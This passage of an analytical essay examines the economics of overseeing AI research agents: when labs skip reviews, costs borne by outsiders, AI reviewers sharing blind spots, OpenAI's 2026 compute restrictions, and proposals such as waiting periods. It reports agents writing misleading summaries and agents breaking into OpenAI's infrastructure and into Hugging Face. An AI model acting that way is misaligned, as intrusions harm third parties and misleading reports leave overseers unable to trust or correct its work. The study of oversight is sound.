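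At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 to 1, a person who spent the whole day reviewing would have had 2.6 hours for each agent-workday. The table also shows the time available to someone who spends a quarter of the day reviewing.

| Agent-workdays per human workday | Reviewing all day | Reviewing a quarter of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (OpenAI, August) | 2.6 hours | 39 minutes |
| 5.7 (OpenAI, October) | 1.4 hours | 21 minutes |
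| 10 | 48 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 100 | 4.8 minutes | 72 seconds |

If one person oversaw 100 agents, a full-time reviewer reading 250 words a minute could read about 1,200 words per agent each workday. That might cover the agent's own summary, but agents in Epoch AI's tests wrote misleading summaries. People also had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Agents would have to become much more independent before one person could oversee 100 of them.

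Many researchers already supervise several agents at once. The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents at once. OpenAI's similar count in September included subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. So a peak of four could mean four unrelated projects, or one agent with three helpers, which is much easier to follow.

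The peak is also higher than the usual load. October's 5.7 agent-workdays are about 46 hours of running time, or just under two agents at any moment if the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. Most of the work would then happen outside the researcher's working day, so the researcher could inspect what an agent did overnight but couldn't correct it along the way.

### When skipping a review saves money

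Let e be the chance that a piece of work contains a serious error, d the chance that a review catches it, and H the loss if nobody does. The review takes v hours of a person's time at w dollars an hour, and the delay costs k. A lab saves money by skipping the review when

wv + k > e × d × H

The left side is the cost of the review in wages and delay, and the right side is the average loss it prevents.

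Suppose a review takes half an hour at $300 an hour and causes $50 of delay, so it costs $200. If 4% of the work contains a serious error and a review catches half of those errors, each review saves an average of 2% of what a serious error would cost. The lab should therefore review work only if a serious error in it would cost more than $10,000, though small changes in these assumptions would move that threshold.

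| Change | Review only if an error could cost more than |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| The reviewer's time becomes 3.2 times as valuable | $26,500 |
| The delay costs $850 instead of $50 | $50,000 |
| Agents make a tenth as many serious errors | $100,000 |

The last row gives the most common argument for reducing oversight. It is partly right, because work that is almost certainly fine isn't worth half an hour of checking. But the lab's total losses depend on how much work its agents do as well as how often they fail. If agents make a tenth as many serious errors per task but do thirty times as many tasks, the lab gets three times as many serious errors, even though the lower error rate gives it reason to review a smaller share of the work.

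A lab that can't review everything can still check a random sample. If reviewers examine 100 tasks thoroughly and find no serious errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. This helps the lab decide which kinds of work to trust, but it is almost useless for catching rare disasters, because an error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample. To guard against those, the lab has to decide in advance which actions could do enough damage to need approval every time.

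### Losses that fall on other people

The rule gives the right amount of review only if the lab bears the whole loss. If the lab bears only a share b of it, it compares the cost of a review with b × e × d × H.

If an error would cost $50,000 and the other numbers are as before, a $200 review prevents $1,000 of losses on average. If the lab would bear only a tenth of the loss, the review saves it $100, so the lab skips the review, even though it would leave the lab and everyone else $800 better off in total. The error cost above which the lab reviews work rises from $10,000 to $100,000.

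Some of the losses from automated research fall on people outside the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in despite having no part in causing it.

Competition also distorts how labs weigh delay. A lab counts the ground it loses to rivals as part of the harm from delay, but much of that loss is a gain for the rivals. If every lab spent the same extra week on review, none would fall behind the others. Labs that decide separately therefore put too much weight on delay and too little on harm to outsiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute.

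Making labs pay for the damage they cause would raise b. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation for frontier labs and proposes leaving existing liability law in place, so that following the new rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

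That seems right, particularly for the largest losses. A court can't collect more than a company has, so if a disaster cost ten times what a lab was worth, b could be at most 0.1 even if the lab took all the blame. Under the liability rules Amodei supports, a company also pays only when it has failed to take reasonable care, and a lab could meet that standard and still review less than it should.

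### Can AI review AI?

AI reviewers can read everything an agent does, which people can't do when each oversees many agents. With 100 agents per person, a full-time reviewer has 4.8 minutes for each agent-workday. If AI reviewers cleared 95% of the work and escalated the rest, the person would have 96 minutes for each escalated agent-workday. That is better than a quick human look at everything only if the AI reviewers escalate the work that most needs human attention.

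Copies of one model may all miss the same errors. Suppose each AI reviewer catches half of all serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, five reviewers together miss only 3%. Now suppose 30% of errors are undetectable by any copy, perhaps because the copies rely on the same wrong assumption about how a training method works. Each copy still catches half of all errors, but adding copies cannot reduce the share missed below 30%.

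| Reviewers | Errors missed if mistakes are independent | Errors missed if 30% are invisible to every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AI | 50% | 50% |
| 2 AIs | 25% | 36% |
| 5 AIs | 3% | 30% |
| 5 AIs and a person | 1.6% | 15% |

The person in the last row also catches half of all errors, but misses different ones from the AIs. Human review prevents far more damage when the AIs tend to miss the same errors than when their misses are independent. If 4% of the work contains a serious error and a human review costs $200, adding the person to five AI reviewers is worthwhile when an error could cost more than a certain threshold. That threshold is about $33,000 if the AIs tend to miss the same errors, and $320,000 if their misses are independent.

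The case for keeping human reviewers depends more on whether they notice different things from AI reviewers than on whether they are better at reviewing. Anthropic's retrospective test gives some evidence that they do, since its automated reviewer caught bugs that people had presumably missed. The test doesn't show how much people would add to AI review of AI-written code, where shared errors are most likely. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work is a reason to be cautious about relying on AI review alone.

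A lab could estimate the overlap by planting known errors in agents' work and comparing which ones its AI and human reviewers miss. Using another developer's model as the reviewer might reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar text probably share some errors.

Programs that check work mechanically avoid much of this problem. A proof checker, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Where such a program exists, people can spend their time checking whether the agent proved the right thing.

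OpenAI's work in mathematics shows how much checking AI-generated research can still need. On October 6, 2026, the company released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised another fourteen that same day and made more fixes later in the month.

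The episode also shows how the cost of one error can grow. If other agents build on a faulty result before anyone checks it, the lab has to redo their work too. Faster agents raise H in the rule because they can build more on a wrong result before a person finds the mistake. This favors reviewing early results that a lot of later work will depend on, even if the lab skips most other reviews.

AI research has fewer perfect checks than mathematics. A program can confirm that a training run's scores went up, but ruling out luck requires rerunning the experiment, which takes more compute. A lab that is short of chips therefore has a reason to skimp on these reruns.

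### What restrictions cost OpenAI

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 offer rare evidence of how much safeguards can slow a lab's work. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

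The restrictions that followed on August 7 applied only to Astra, the newest class of models, which staff had to run in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by only 17.2%, but that increase offset about 85% of Astra's reduction.

These percentages imply that the other models were using almost three times as many GPUs as Astra, so Astra had about a quarter of the total. The restrictions freed about 15% of all the GPUs in this category, and other work absorbed all but about 2%.

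The reassigned chips may have been less useful for their new tasks. If all the chips had been equally valuable before, and the reassigned ones were 90% as useful afterwards, the lab lost the equivalent of about 4% of this compute for the week. If they were only half as useful, it lost about 9%. Either loss is far smaller than one might infer from the 59.2% fall.

This is decent evidence against the claim that restricting a dangerous model must stop a lab's research. But it covers only one week of reinforcement learning. The baseline was also unusual, because in the weeks before August 7 most of the GPUs used for Astra-class runs went to testing the new safety and security measures. The end of those tests may explain some of the fall. The figures also leave out the time researchers spent moving their work and anything they could have learned only from Astra.

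The same result is discouraging for anyone who wants restrictions to slow a lab down. OpenAI concludes that compute affected by new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" within research. Because the compute can be redirected, a narrow restriction can make the use of one model safer with little loss to the lab, but it may barely change the pace of the lab's other research. The July shutdown affected far more of the lab's training, so there were fewer other uses for the compute.

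### Proposals to slow automated research

Proposals for slowing automated research restrict different inputs, so labs would adjust to them in different ways.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What the lab can still use freely |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | The quality of agents | Older agents, chips and people |
| Required reviews | New training runs and uses of new models | Everything it already has approval for |
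| A limit on research compute | Experiments | Agents and people |

Amodei's draft framework includes a waiting period, several kinds of review, and thresholds that would block training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, sees great benefits in the technology, and believes companies can build it safely.

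Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic, which declared in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

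Waiting to use a new model sets research back by much less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make researchers 25% more productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, it would make research 13% faster, so waiting 60 days to use it would set research back about seven days. If the new model would double researchers' productivity, the same wait would set research back about 19 days. The setback is largest when a model is much better than the last one, which is also when people have the most reason to want time to study it.

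Delaying one model also delays its successors, so the total delay is longer than the original one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated this effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with Amodei's September argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

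The exact figures deserve some skepticism, because under the same group's main forecasting model, the acceleration that METR later found had less than a 4% chance of happening. The mechanism is much more convincing. A lab loses little by using the old AI model for another two months if it is almost as good as the new one.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He compares frontier research to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop, while Anthropic's offer is more like slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

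The best argument for a fixed wait is that it becomes more restrictive as research speeds up. If a lab trains a new frontier model every six months, a 60-day wait is a third of the cycle. If agents cut the work to a few weeks, the wait becomes the slowest step. Each cycle, in which a new model does the research that leads to its successor, would take at least 60 days, so a lab could complete at most six a year. With a 14-day wait, it could complete up to 26, which makes the shorter wait a very weak safeguard against runaway acceleration.

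Labs worry about delay mainly because of their rivals. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, Amodei also says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

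A legally required wait would keep American labs from falling behind each other by waiting, but they could still lose ground to China. They would lose well under 60 days per model, though, because most research would continue during the wait, which is also why critics call the proposal weak. It is inconsistent to argue both that the wait would surrender the lead to China and that it would have almost no effect.

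Amodei's framework would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally, or releases it. Government or licensed outside testers could block training inside a lab. Evaluators with employee-like access would also work inside the lab, much as supervisors work inside banks.

These reviews keep humans in the role of authorizing major steps, which stays affordable however many agents a lab runs. An outside reviewer can also refuse risks that a lab would take because it bears only part of the losses.

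But reviewers would be as short of time as the lab's own staff. METR needed about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. A lab that trained a new model every two months could be on its next one before such a review was finished. Faster reviews would need either many more people or heavy use of AI, which would bring back the problem of shared errors. Reviewers might also approve almost everything once a refusal would hold up billions of dollars of work.

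The choice of reviewer matters at least as much as the length of the review. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary measures, particularly because Amodei calls Anthropic's own steps experiments, not permanent commitments. It applies less to government reviews, although governments have far less information than the labs.

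Public data would narrow that gap. Anthropic has started to publish a measure of how well it can oversee its agents' actions and intervene in them. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards automated research. Publishing this data would make it harder for a lab to hide cuts to its reviews, though it wouldn't prevent them.

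Tadepalli favors restricting research compute because compute appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Such a limit would slow experiments but leave labs free to choose which models to use and which ideas to pursue.

The effect of a rule that cuts a lab's research compute depends on what happens to the freed chips. Suppose agents do all of the lab's research labor, the lab splits its chips evenly between agents and experiments, and the rule halves its research compute. The table uses Greenblatt's weights, first with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, as in Greenblatt's rule, and then with a lower σ, which makes labor and compute stronger complements.

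| What the lab does with the freed chips | Fall in pace, σ = 1 | Fall in pace, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them idle | 27% | 31% |
| Runs 50% more agents | 9% | 21% |

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that labs would quickly find other uses for the chips. A limit on the total compute for agents and experiments would close this gap, because halving both would halve the pace whatever the value of σ. But it would also restrict the AI reviewers that a highly automated lab needs.

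Any such limit would be hard to enforce from outside, because the same chips train models, run experiments, power agents and serve customers. Regulators would need detailed records of how each lab used its chips, and Anthropic's published measures of its compute allocation are a start. A fixed limit would also weaken over time as better software got more research out of each chip, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

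Safety research also uses experiments. An exemption would protect it, but someone would have to judge which experiments qualify, and many serve both safety and capabilities research. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of progress should cover how best to use compute that falls under new controls. Regulators could, for instance, let a lab keep using chips above the limit to test and monitor its models, but not to run more agents for capabilities research.

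A lab can also move people to safety work. Parekh reports that Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. If judgement is scarce, moving people could slow research more than removing the same share of agents. In the earlier example with ten times as much agent work and a σ of 0.5, losing a tenth of the judgement reduces output by about 9%, while losing a tenth of the agents reduces it by about 1%. The people who move can also check what the agents do.
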